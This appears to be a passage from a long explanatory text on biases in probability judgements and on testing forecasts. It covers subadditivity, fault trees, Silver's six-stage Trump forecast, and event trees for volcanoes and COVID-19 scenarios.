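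Another source of the error, according to *The Bayesian Sampler*, is that some examples come to mind more easily than others. People estimate that a novel contains more seven-letter words ending in "ing" than seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, though the second group includes the first. Likewise, a forecaster who thinks of an invasion can readily imagine a diplomatic break, but may not think of any cause when asked only about the break.

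### How splitting a branch raises its probability

Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) built a general account of such judgements in *Support Theory*. Its central idea is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of supporting evidence, *s*, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

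Splitting a description into parts usually increases its total support, because the parts remind people of things they had overlooked. Suppose "the coalition lasts" and "the coalition falls" each have a support of 4, so each has a judged probability of 0.5. If the planner replaces "the coalition falls" with a collapse, an early election and a caretaker government, each with a support of 2, the total support for a fall rises to 6 and its judged probability rises to 0.6, even though the planner has learned nothing new about the country.

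Probability judgements are subadditive when people's estimates for the parts of a possibility add up to more than their estimate for the whole. Tversky and Koehler asked students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen American death was due to various causes. The average answer for "natural causes" was 58 percent. Students who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave 22, 18 and 33 percent, a total of 73. For "unnatural causes", the figure rose from 32 percent to 53 when the question separated accidents, homicides and the rest.

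Expertise does not remove the effect. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, general practitioners judged the probabilities of several possible diagnoses for invented patients. Their probabilities added up to more than 100 percent for all three cases with several diagnoses, whether they answered in words, numbers or both. The excess was larger when the researchers replaced "other" with a list of specific diseases.

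At a fork with only two branches, people's answers usually do add up to about 1. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers an explanation. Suppose people judge a probability by bringing *N* examples to mind, then adjust the result because so few examples are unreliable. For an event whose true probability is *p*, the average judgement is

(*Np* + α) / (*N* + 2α)

where α is the size of the adjustment. With ten examples and an α of 1, the average judgement is 0.08 for an impossible event and 0.92 for a certain one. At a two-way fork, the unlikely branch gains as much as the likely one loses. With *M* branches judged one at a time, the total exceeds 1 by (*M* − 2)α/(*N* + 2α). That is 0.17 for four branches and 0.50 for eight.

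### The car that would not start

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a branch is left out. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some students saw the full tree, while others saw one with three of the named branches missing. The researchers told the students that the named branches probably did not cover everything, and asked them to divide 100 starting failures among the branches they saw.

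Students who saw the full tree put 7.8 percent of failures under "other". If the students who saw a shorter tree had allowed for the missing branches, they would have added those branches' shares to "other". The figures in this table come from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), which also reports a repeat of the test with professional mechanics.

| Group and missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" if fully adjusted | "Other" as judged |
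|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share to "other", while the students who saw the same tree moved 16 percent. Slovic and colleagues are therefore a little harsh in concluding that the mechanics were almost as insensitive as the students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they adjusted incompletely. The groups of mechanics were small, with 13 seeing the full tree and 16 the shorter one.

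The experiment shows that people's answers depended on the diagram, but not which diagram gave more accurate answers, because it did not compare them with real repair records. In a second study, people who saw a shorter tree also thought a starting failure was less likely overall. *Fault Trees*, the original article by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, reports that a branch seemed more important when it was presented as two separate branches.

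Russo and Kolzow, in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), tested why people do not move the probability of omitted causes to "other". The main reason was that causes nobody mentions don't come to mind. Ambiguous categories can also contribute. Someone who thinks of a worn spark plug may file it under "engine" if the tree has no ignition branch. An "other" branch is therefore weak protection for a scenario tree, because planners may still give it far too little probability.

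### Experts on the Cuban missile crisis

Political experts judging a past fork know how it turned out, which could make them less willing to take the alternatives seriously. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics think about such alternatives and measured each expert's need for closure, a preference for firm answers over open questions.

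In one experiment, experts looked back at the crisis of October 1962, when the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba. For successive points in the crisis, they judged the probability that it would end peacefully and, separately, the probability that it would end more violently. The two probabilities should total 1 at each point. A control group judged the violent endings as a single possibility. For another group, the researchers split these endings into subsets, for example by whether the fighting spread beyond the Caribbean and whether anyone used nuclear weapons.

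Among experts with a low need for closure, the totals averaged 1.12 in the control group and 1.38 in the group that saw the subsets. A second experiment asked how likely it had been at various dates over several centuries that the West would come to dominate the world. The researchers split the alternatives to Western domination, such as domination by another civilisation or by none, into subsets. The totals averaged 1.09 in the control group and 1.41 in the group that saw the subsets.

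The more open-minded experts were inconsistent because they imagined a new story for each subset of outcomes and gave it some probability without taking enough away from the others. Experts with strong theories and a high need for closure tended towards the opposite fault, denying that history could easily have gone another way.

Tetlock and Lebow reply that splitting may still be useful as a correction for hindsight bias, because an expert who knows that the missile crisis ended peacefully may have underestimated the violent endings. Suppose an expert gives peace 0.80 and the violent endings 0.58. These add up to 1.38, so at least one estimate is wrong, but we can't tell which from the total. War may really have been that likely, in which case the 0.80 is too high, or splitting the violent endings into subsets may have inflated the 0.58. The crisis can't be repeated to find out. Splitting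 is therefore a reasonable way to make a confident expert think again, but the raw totals should not go into a scenario tree.

### "It would have happened anyway"

Experts can defend a theory in several ways against the suggestion that history nearly went differently. They can deny that the triggering event could have been different, or deny that the difference would have mattered. They can also accept both points and argue that later events would have returned history to its course. For example, a believer in nuclear deterrence can grant that Kennedy might easily have ordered an air strike on the Cuban missile sites, then argue that fear of nuclear war would soon have stopped both governments. The claim that some other event would have started the First World War has the same form.

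Such arguments can be correct, because some processes do return to their earlier path, as the best songs did in the music experiments after false download counts had pushed them down. On a scenario tree, the argument means that two branches separate and then lead to the same end state. The expert should be able to say which later events would bring the branches together and how likely each event is. If deterrence had a 90 percent chance of stopping the fighting after an air strike, the strike would still have carried a 10 percent risk of a wider war.

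Tetlock and Lebow's results give a reason to ask for those numbers. Experts who were committed to a general law of history and liked closure were more likely to reject near misses. If thinking style helps to predict an expert's answer, that answer is probably not based on the historical evidence alone.

### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame at the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance of surviving each stage, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6 percent.

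By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied that he would pass the last two with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, but prediction markets put his chance of nomination at about 0.75. Trump won the nomination.

One surprising outcome doesn't prove that the 2 percent estimate was wrong, since events with that probability happen one time in fifty. The gap between 0.25 and 0.75 in March is more informative. In an essay on the forecast, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that a low starting estimate might have been reasonable, but argued that the later stages were wrong. He called the general error the multiple-stage fallacy.

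The main problem is that each probability must assume success at every earlier stage. Success at one stage is evidence about the candidate, so it should raise the probabilities for later stages. Suppose one candidate in ten is strong and passes each stage with probability 0.9, while the rest are weak and pass each with probability 0.45. Nobody can tell them apart at first, so an unknown candidate has about a 50 percent chance of passing the first stage.

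Of 1,000 such candidates, 100 are strong and 900 are weak. About 66 strong and 37 weak ones pass the first four stages, so a candidate who gets that far is probably strong. About 53 strong and 7 weak ones pass all six. The probability of passing each stage, given that the candidate passed the earlier ones, rises from 0.50 to 0.53, 0.59, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.80. The product of these probabilities is 6.1 percent, about four times the 1.5 percent that comes from using the first probability for every stage. A candidate who has passed four stages has a 59 percent chance of passing the last two, compared with a 6 percent chance of passing all six at the start.

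Forecasters who know this rule can still fail to follow it, because they struggle to imagine how surprised they would be if the earlier stages happened. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia article based on Yudkowsky's argument, suggests that Silver was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015 collecting delegates the following spring, when he needed to picture a Trump who had already won early primaries against a large field.

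A forecast can also be too low because it omits routes to the outcome. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so he never needed to survive the sixth stage of Silver's forecast. A forecaster who requires both a delegate majority and a convention victory, each with probability 0.5, gets 0.25. If a majority settles the matter, and a candidate without one still has a 20 percent chance at the convention, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Yudkowsky did not think omitted routes had played a critical role in Silver's forecast, but Arbital includes the unneeded stage as an example of the problem.

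Splitting a path into more stages can also make its outcome look less likely. If a cautious forecaster never gives any stage a probability above 0.9, an outcome that requires ten stages cannot have a probability above 0.35, and one that requires twenty cannot exceed about 0.12. A sceptic can use this to make almost anything look improbable. The same effect can also arise unintentionally. The sampling formula lowers a true probability of 0.9 to 0.83, which over six stages reduces the product from 0.53 to 0.33. This pull towards the middle makes a long chain of likely stages look too improbable, just as it makes the probabilities in a long list of alternatives total more than 1.

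According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver explained in May 2016 that the early forecasts had been "educated guesses" rather than the output of a statistical model, and that there were too few precedents to justify so low a probability. In 2011 he had criticised experts for dismissing another outsider, Herman Cain, who then dropped out of the race. Silver thought he had overcorrected after that and become the overconfident expert himself.

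In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, the neuroscientist and election analyst Sam Wang (2016) agreed with Silver that the lack of a real model was a mistake, and discussed Silver's suggestion that the starting estimate should have been 10 to 12 percent. Trump's nomination is about six times as probable under that estimate as under 2 percent, so it is fair evidence for the higher figure. Wang's earlier post, *Did data journalism lose*, argued that analysts could have recognised Trump as a serious contender by January 2016, and that FiveThirtyEight had committed itself to the six-stage theory. An earlier Business Insider report shows that Silver was still giving odds well below 20 percent in the months after the original article. A tree built in August needed new probabilities after every stage that Trump survived.

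### The case for breaking a forecast into stages

Yudkowsky concluded that people should avoid this style of reasoning altogether. The software developer Jeff Kaufman disagreed. Yudkowsky had also criticised his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work for someone who signed up. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, that the alternative routes people had proposed seemed much less likely than the main one, and that he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy.

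A reader of the essay explained in a comment why conditioning is still difficult in Kaufman's case. Kaufman's estimates implied only about a 3 percent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, cryonics would probably have become a large and successful industry, which would also be more likely to develop a way to revive people. Kaufman would have had to adjust about 30 probabilities for this kind of surprise. Another commenter, who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time, though this is only one person's account.

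Experiments also offer some support. J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 people either a whole problem or the same problem in parts. People did better with the parts, especially when they knew little about the subject. The problems involved estimating quantities, where errors in the parts can cancel out. But when the probability given to every stage of a chain is too low, the errors compound.

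*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test, which used AI forecasters on 500 questions about real events. For each question, an AI agent wrote three to five smaller questions that would help to answer it. A model researched and forecast the smaller questions, and another model used the results to make the final forecast. The Brier score fell from 0.141 to 0.132. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower scores are better.

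The method with smaller questions did better in 94.4 percent of repeated resamplings of the questions, so the improvement is probably real. But the smaller questions also brought in extra research, mostly from two days later, which may explain part of the gain. The whole gain came from better calibration, meaning that the forecast probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't.

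Bosse and colleagues had the AI use the smaller forecasts as evidence for judging the whole question, rather than multiply them. This supports breaking a question up to find out what matters, but not relying on the product of a long chain of forecasts.

The same data also give a reason to keep breaking forecasts into stages. Only 29 percent of the events in the full set of 1,499 questions happened, but the AI models' average forecasts were between 37 and 42 percent. For questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced action within three months, the answer was almost always "no". Governments have to draft, negotiate and approve before they act, and a forecaster who lists those steps is less likely to forget that any of them can cause a delay.

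### What "50 percent" means

Six estimates of 50 percent in a row look more like a way of saying "I don't know" than a judgment that all six forks were nearly even. If so, Silver's calculation turned ignorance about each stage into strong confidence about the result.

Surveys that ask for probabilities produce an excess of answers at exactly 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) argue in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* that some respondents use "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty, without meaning that the event would happen in half of all such cases.

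When one of two answers must be right, someone who has no idea which it is can reasonably answer 0.5. In the experiments on causes of death that Slovic and colleagues describe, people who gave even odds that they had picked the more common of two causes were right 53 or 54 percent of the time. But ignorance is a poor reason to answer 0.5 to a question such as "Will the government resign by June?" With outcomes like those in Bosse and colleagues' question set, always answering 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25, and always answering 0.29 would give a better score of 0.21. Someone who knows nothing about a three-way fork also has as much reason to answer 0.33 as 0.5.

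An expert's forecast of 50 percent may reflect balanced evidence or a lack of knowledge, and a planner looking for near-even forks, where small events matter most, needs to know which. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and another is equally likely to have any bias. The chance of heads on the first toss is 0.5 for both, but after three heads in a row it is still 0.5 for the fair coin and 0.8 for the other. An expert who has studied a coalition closely and thinks the budget vote is balanced is like someone holding the fair coin, and will change the forecast only for news that bears on the vote itself. An expert who has just heard of the country should change it after reading almost anything about the place.

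A forecaster who says 50 percent may be estimating a probability or may just be unsure. One can often tell which by asking how the forecast would change after a particular event, or by asking about the other branches. If someone gives 50 percent each to an early election, a caretaker government and a lasting coalition, the total is 150 percent, so these can't be the probabilities of a three-way fork. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, used extra questions of this kind to correct for people who say 0.5 when they mean they are unsure.

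### Remedies and how much they help

The simplest remedy for subadditivity is to rescale the probabilities at each fork so they add up to 1. If an expert gives peace 0.80 and violence 0.58, dividing both by 1.38 gives 0.58 and 0.42. Rescaling makes the numbers usable in a tree but does not make them accurate. The students' 73 percent for natural deaths and 53 percent for unnatural ones become 58 and 42 percent, while the real shares were about 92 and 8. Rescaling also does not make up for a missing branch, because everyone in the car experiment had to make their answers total 100 and the error still occurred.

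Asking about a fork in both directions reveals inconsistencies that rescaling alone would hide. Tetlock and Lebow describe good judgement as going back and forth between why events turned out as they did and how they could have turned out otherwise, until the answers fit together. For Trump in 2015, the second question would have been how likely each of his rivals was to win. A 2 percent chance for Trump left 98 percent for the rest of the field. Listing the rivals one by one would probably have inflated their total, just as listing the stages lowered Trump's chance, so a forecaster should expect the two sets of answers to be inconsistent and use the inconsistency to look for the faulty estimate. Tetlock and Lebow's totals measure the size of such inconsistencies, but not how much accuracy improves when experts resolve them, because the alternatives to past events have no known outcome.

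Other studies used problems with checkable answers. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, 43 analysts solved probability problems before and after a short lesson on laying out the information. After the lesson, their probabilities came closer to adding up to 1 and to following the rules for updating on evidence. The second test came immediately after the lesson, so the study does not show how long the improvement lasts.

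Combining several people's judgements helps more. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked analysts to judge the probabilities of competing hypotheses. The analysts' answers changed when the researchers split a hypothesis into parts, and training in a standard intelligence method for comparing hypotheses did not make them more accurate. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 1 and averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues also gave more weight to forecasters whose own answers contradicted one another less, which improved accuracy by up to 30 percent compared with a simple average.

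Consistency suggests care, but a consistent group can still share a blind spot. If none of the analysts has thought of a postponed budget vote, averaging their probabilities will not add that branch to the tree. Planners can reduce this risk by asking each person to list the possible outcomes before anyone sees the tree. For a long chain of stages, they can also ask separately for the probability of the final outcome and compare it with the product of the stage probabilities. If the two differ by a factor of four, as they do for the strong and weak candidates, someone should check whether the probability at each stage assumes success at all the earlier ones.

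## Numerical trees tested against outcomes

A scenario tree can be free of inconsistencies and still have the wrong probabilities. These errors can be found only by comparing the probabilities with outcomes, and each tree provides few outcomes to compare because events follow one path and never reach the branch points on the others.

### Scoring the path that happened

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero at best and more negative for worse forecasts. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities at its forks, so its score is the sum of the scores at those forks. If the budget fails and an early election follows, the budget tree scores ln 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −1.39. A planner who gave 0.7 to the failure and 0.8 to an election following it would score −0.36 − 0.22 = −0.58.

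These scores don't depend on what either planner wrote about a passed budget. The budget tree gave the coalition a 0.6 chance of lasting the year if the budget passed, but 0.01 or 0.99 would have scored the same. Evidence about that fork has to come from other years or other countries.

Even when events reach a fork, one result is also weak evidence about the probabilities assigned there. Suppose the true probability that the budget passes is two thirds, and one planner says so while another says 0.5. The better forecast scores 0.29 more than the other if the budget passes and 0.41 less if it fails. Its average gain is only 0.06 per budget, so luck can easily hide its advantage.

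Telling a branch probability of 0.50 from one of 0.67 takes about 70 comparable cases by the usual statistical standards, which allow a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where there is none and require an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. If the true probability that a budget passes is 0.50, between 27 and 43 of 70 budgets will pass about 95 percent of the time. If it is 0.67, 44 or more will pass about 80 percent of the time. About a dozen cases are enough to tell 0.50 from 0.90, because the difference is larger.

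Testing forks deep in a tree takes many more trees, because fewer trees reach them. Half of all budget trees reach the fork that follows a passed budget, so collecting 70 cases of that fork takes about 140 trees. Collecting 70 cases of a fork that comes after four 50-50 forks takes about 1,120 trees.

Because comparable cases are rare, forecasters often pool different forks. They collect all the events they gave a 70 percent chance and check whether about 70 percent happened. This tests the forecasters' general calibration, not their judgement of any one fork. If half of those events really had a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, about 70 percent would still be expected to happen.

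The best tests therefore come from processes that repeat. The 2016 Republican primaries happened once, so their result could not show whether Silver's 2 percent estimate was right. But volcanoes become restless repeatedly, and a pandemic produces new data every week in every state.

### Counting volcanic unrest

Newhall and Hoblitt (2002), in *Constructing event trees for volcanic crises*, set out a nine-step tree that runs from whether a volcano becomes restless to whether a particular person dies. Some of the probabilities can be estimated by counting past events. Newhall and Hoblitt imagine a volcano with 400 years of records, in which magma rose 16 times and eight of those episodes led to eruptions. A new episode therefore has a 0.5 chance of leading to an eruption, which is 25 times the volcano's ordinary chance of erupting in a given year. If magma had risen without an eruption 72 times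 instead of eight, the probability would be 8/80, or 0.1.

Real volcanoes differ in the same way. According to Newhall and Hoblitt, more than half of the magma intrusions at Kilauea in Hawaii lead to eruptions, but only one or two in ten episodes of unrest do at large volcanoes with thick, silica-rich magma. A forecaster who estimates probabilities by counting past cases therefore has to choose which volcanoes are comparable.

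The rest of the example follows one resident of a town 10 kilometres from the volcano. Multiplying the probabilities along the path gives about a 1 in 1,000 probability that this person dies in a pyroclastic flow (an avalanche of hot gas and rock) from a moderately large eruption. Researchers could not realistically observe enough outcomes to test that figure directly, but they can test the early forks, where an error of a factor of two would produce the same error in the final figure.

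Newhall and Hoblitt reported "mostly positive results" from using event trees at six volcanoes, but this is an impression rather than a score. *Using multiple data sets to populate probabilistic volcanic event trees*, a later review of the use of trees in volcanic crises, says they focused discussion and helped scientists agree. Trees can do both even if their probabilities are poor.

### Six trees for Sinabung

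Sinabung, a volcano in Sumatra with no recorded eruptions before 2010, began erupting again in September 2013. Over the next 13 months, American and Indonesian scientists built six event trees for it, with forecasts covering two weeks to a year. *Construction of probabilistic event trees for eruption forecasting at Sinabung volcano, Indonesia* (Wright, Pallister and colleagues, 2019) compares the trees' forecasts with what happened.

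The first tree covered two weeks in November 2013. The table shows four of its forecasts as yes-or-no forks. The last three probabilities are conditional, and eruption size is given on the volcanic explosivity index, which runs from 0 to 8.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eruptions continue | 0.70 | Yes | −0.36 |
| The largest has size 2 | 0.55 | Yes | −0.60 |
| A dome of lava forms | 0.25 | No | −0.29 |
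| Small pyroclastic flows travel up to 3 km | 0.05 | Yes | −3.00 |

The most likely path was correct about whether eruptions would continue and how large they would be, but the pyroclastic flows account for about 70 percent of the total loss of 4.24. Logarithmic scoring penalizes a forecaster heavily when an event they thought very unlikely happens, which makes sense here because the flows endangered people living near the volcano.

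Other unlikely events followed, with a complete collapse of the lava dome in January 2014 and a small sideways blast in February. A tree with twenty branches at 5 percent should produce about one such event, so these do not show that the low probabilities were wrong. Judging the probabilities would require also counting all the unlikely events that did not happen, and six trees for one volcano are too few for that.

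The forecasts of how long the eruption would last were too low. In May 2014 the scientists gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance of lasting at least another year, and in October they gave it about 30 percent. It was still going in May 2017. In the database of similar eruptions they had in October, half of those that had already lasted as long went on for more than another year. They chose a lower figure partly because the lava flow was already large for its type. But the flow stopped growing at about the time a new dome started to form at the summit, so its size was a poor guide to the length of the whole eruption. A forecast of 50 percent, taken straight from the database, would have had a log score of −0.69, which is better than the −1.20 for their 30 percent. This is only one case, but it favours starting from the record of similar eruptions and departing from it only for good reasons.

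In May 2014 two groups filled in the same tree and reached different probabilities, partly because they used different definitions of the size of an eruption already under way. Wright and colleagues also found that the trees were confusing when branches could occur together, and recommended mutually exclusive branches in which activity grows, stays the same or declines.

### Bayesian event trees

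A Bayesian event tree gives each fork a range of possible probabilities instead of a single number. For a volcano, the initial ranges come from its history and that of similar volcanoes, and a program revises them as measurements arrive. Wright and colleagues describe how, at Vesuvius, experts decided beforehand which levels of earthquakes, ground movement and other signs would indicate unrest or a likely eruption. This makes the judgements explicit before a crisis, while scientists still have time to argue about them.

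A good test of a numerical tree needs a volcano that is both well monitored and often active. Vesuvius has not erupted since 1944, so there are no eruptions against which to test its tree. Sinabung erupted often enough to test forecasts, but it had no earlier monitoring records from which to set the levels, and the scientists there judged the Bayesian method too complex and opaque for the crisis.

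A Bayesian network, which links signs to their possible causes, had one real test on the Greek island of Santorini. In March 2012 the British volcanologist Willy Aspinall entered observations of swelling ground, gas and earthquakes. *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013) reports that the network gave a 37 percent chance of nothing, 32 percent of rising magma that fails to erupt, 30 percent of lava appearing first, and 0.4 percent of an explosion first. The network had therefore put the chance of no eruption at about 70 percent, and the unrest ended without one. That is a reasonable result, but the outcome would also have been consistent with a forecast of 50 or 90 percent.

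### The long record at Soufrière Hills

The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat provides a much longer record. It began erupting in July 1995 and destroyed the main town, Plymouth. The population fell from about 12,000 to just over 4,000. From 1997 a panel of scientists estimated the probabilities of future events, usually every six months and for the year ahead.

The organisers first ask each expert questions with known answers, and give more weight to those who judge their own uncertainty well. The panel then considers 10 to 30 scenarios. In a typical question, the experts estimate the probability that, given current conditions, the first significant development within the next year will be lava starting to flow again. In one session the panel's middle estimate was 34 percent, with a range from 6 to 66 percent. Asking only about the first development makes the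 branches exclusive. It also means that each forecast lapses at the next significant event, because that event changes the conditions on which the experts based it.

Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, tested 110 of these probabilities with the Brier skill score, which is

BSS = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast) / (Brier score of a baseline)

The score is 1 for a perfect forecast, zero for one that does no better than the baseline and negative for one that does worse. The baseline was an "uninformed" forecast, such as the event's average frequency. According to Aspinall's figures, 84 of the 110 forecasts beat the baseline, including 61 of the 75 that concerned threats to life. Aspinall notes that some of the 14 life-threat forecasts that failed to beat it involved important scenarios, and takes this as a sign that the experts were cautious.

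A count of wins is a weaker test than an average score. Suppose dangerous events happen one time in five, and a careless forecaster always gives them a 1 percent chance. This forecaster beats a constant 20 percent baseline in the 80 percent of cases where nothing happens. But the forecaster's average Brier score is worse, at 0.196 against 0.160 for the baseline, because the score penalizes confident misses heavily. A record of 76 percent wins could therefore come from good or bad forecasting.

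The 110 forecasts also contain fewer than 110 independent cases, because forecasts for the next twelve months were made every six months about the same volcano and so overlap. The scientists who scored the forecasts had helped to make them.

Other evidence makes careless forecasting unlikely. Aspinall and Wadge report that no hazard surprised the scientists and that none was larger than their scenarios allowed. The volcano killed 19 people in June 1997 and nobody between then and the time of their report. The lack of later deaths can't be used to test the probabilities, because the forecasts helped to keep people away. Several pyroclastic flows travelled far enough that they could easily have killed people if access had not been restricted.

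### Mount Spurr in 2025

Mount Spurr, about 120 kilometres west of Anchorage in Alaska, became restless in 2024. The Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Information Statement* (2025), issued on 6 February, described three possible futures. The scientists considered no eruption and an explosive eruption from a side vent called Crater Peak equally likely, and an eruption from the summit less likely.

If the three futures in this statement cover every possibility, the two equally likely ones must each have a probability between one third and one half. The probability of an eruption from one vent or the other was therefore between one half and two thirds, so an eruption was somewhat more likely than not, even though the statement gave "no eruption" the same probability as the most likely eruption.

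In early March, a flight over Mount Spurr measured about 450 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a day, up from less than 50 in December, and high concentrations of carbon dioxide at Crater Peak. Scientists had seen similar carbon dioxide readings before eruptions elsewhere, including at Redoubt, another Alaskan volcano, in 2009. In *Likelihood of Mount Spurr eruption in the next few weeks or months* (2025), the observatory called an eruption "likely, but not certain" and judged an explosive eruption the most likely of four scenarios.

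By 17 April the forecast had moved back toward no eruption. Earthquakes had become slightly less frequent, the swelling of the ground had slowed or paused, and bad weather had prevented gas flights for almost a month. The observatory's *Spurr Information Statement April 17, 2025* also found that the March gas readings were similar to those from 2004 to 2006, when Spurr was restless but did not erupt. High gas emissions had thus occurred both before an eruption and without one, so they are a weaker signpost than the comparison with Redoubt alone suggested.

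The observatory's *Spurr Information Statement July 29th 2025* added that most magma intrusions do not reach the surface. On 20 August, its *Volcanic Activity Notice* (2025) returned the alert level to normal and reported that the magma had stopped rising.

The outcome does not show that the March forecast was wrong, since a "likely" eruption may not happen. But the forecast cannot be scored, because the probability of no eruption could have been anything from very small to nearly one half. February's wording limits the score for "no eruption" to between −1.10 and −0.69. The observatory published the direction of each change without its size, so nobody can calculate an odds multiplier for the gas readings either. Words may suit the public, but scientists could also record numbers for later testing.

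The observatory's warnings have a longer record. In *Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness*, Cameron, Prejean and colleagues (2018) examined 53 eruptions at 20 volcanoes and counted a forecast as successful if a formal warning came before the eruption began. They found that even limited earthquake monitoring can detect warning signs at volcanoes that erupt rarely and before larger eruptions. Frequently active volcanoes with low-silica magma remain difficult to forecast. Because the study covered only eruptions, it can show how often warnings came too late, but not how often a warning was followed by no eruption, as at Spurr.

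### The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

Epidemic models cannot predict some events that affect an epidemic's course, such as whether a government will vaccinate children or a new variant will spread. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which started in December 2020, treated such events as branch points. In each round, its organisers chose two uncertainties and two values for each, which gave four scenarios. Between four and nine research teams then projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for three to twelve months under each scenario. The hub did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, so its trees had no probabilities at the first branch point.

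*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) examined the 14 rounds of projections that the hub released between February 2021 and November 2022. Many of the researchers had worked on the hub. They tested separately whether the assumed branches resembled reality and whether the projections were accurate when the branches did.

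For the assumptions, they checked whether the true value fell between the two assumed ones. If two scenarios assumed that 70 and 80 percent of people would be vaccinated, any result between them counted as a success. The true value fell between the assumed ones for 14 of the 19 uncertainties they could check. They lacked the data to check most of the others, including how closely people would follow restrictions.

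This test is easier to pass than one based on which branch happened, since a vaccination rate of 75 percent passes by falling between the two scenarios' values, though it matches neither. Setting the values further apart makes the test easier still. The assumptions sometimes failed anyway. In one round both scenarios set vaccination too low, and in another both set it too high.

Variants that nobody had included were a bigger problem. They overturned the assumptions in seven of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projections, and the hub cancelled another round before release because Omicron had arrived. Like the postponed vote in the budget tree, these variants were omitted branches. From the thirteenth round onwards, the organisers made a possible new variant that could evade immunity one of their two uncertainties. No later variant invalidated the scenarios, though this may be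 partly because the organisers had also defined the new branch more broadly.

Howerton and colleagues tested the projections on only the weeks before an unexpected variant took over and only the scenarios closest to what had happened, which left 31 percent of the scenario-week combinations. The hub's combined projection included a 95 percent interval, a range that should contain the true number 95 percent of the time.

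| Weekly number | True value inside the hub's 95% interval | Inside a typical single model's interval | Error compared with assuming no change | Error compared with four-week forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% | 0.42 | 2.04 |

The last two columns use a score that penalises both wide intervals and results that fall outside them. Values below 1 mean the hub did better than the alternative.

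So even when a branch was close to reality, the true value fell outside the interval about four times as often as it should have. Single models were far more overconfident. The hub combined them by dropping the most extreme values and averaging the remaining probabilities, which preserves the disagreement between models. If one model projects 100 to 200 deaths and another 500 to 600, averaging the probabilities gives a wide range that covers both. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 300 to 400, which is outside both models' ranges.

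Overall, the hub's errors were 39 to 58 percent smaller than those from assuming that numbers would stay at their current level, though it did not do better in every round. It did worse than another project's forecasts made only four weeks ahead. Those forecasts used much newer data, but the hub benefited from having its best scenarios chosen after the event, while the short-term forecasters had only one forecast each. The study can't show which advantage was larger.

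Planners often care most about whether an epidemic is about to grow. The hub's middle projection gave the right direction (up, down or flat) 43 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing and 34 percent for assuming that the current trend would continue. It correctly projected only 24 percent of the increases.

A projection could be wrong even when its scenario followed the correct branch. In the summer of 2021, the scenarios included realistic values for how easily the Delta variant spread, but the projections missed the size and timing of its wave. Vaccine protection faded faster than the models assumed, and people's behaviour changed after a quiet early summer. During the first Omicron wave, both the assumptions and the projections were good. Scientists already had data from South Africa, and the variant infected so many people so quickly that other differences mattered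 less.

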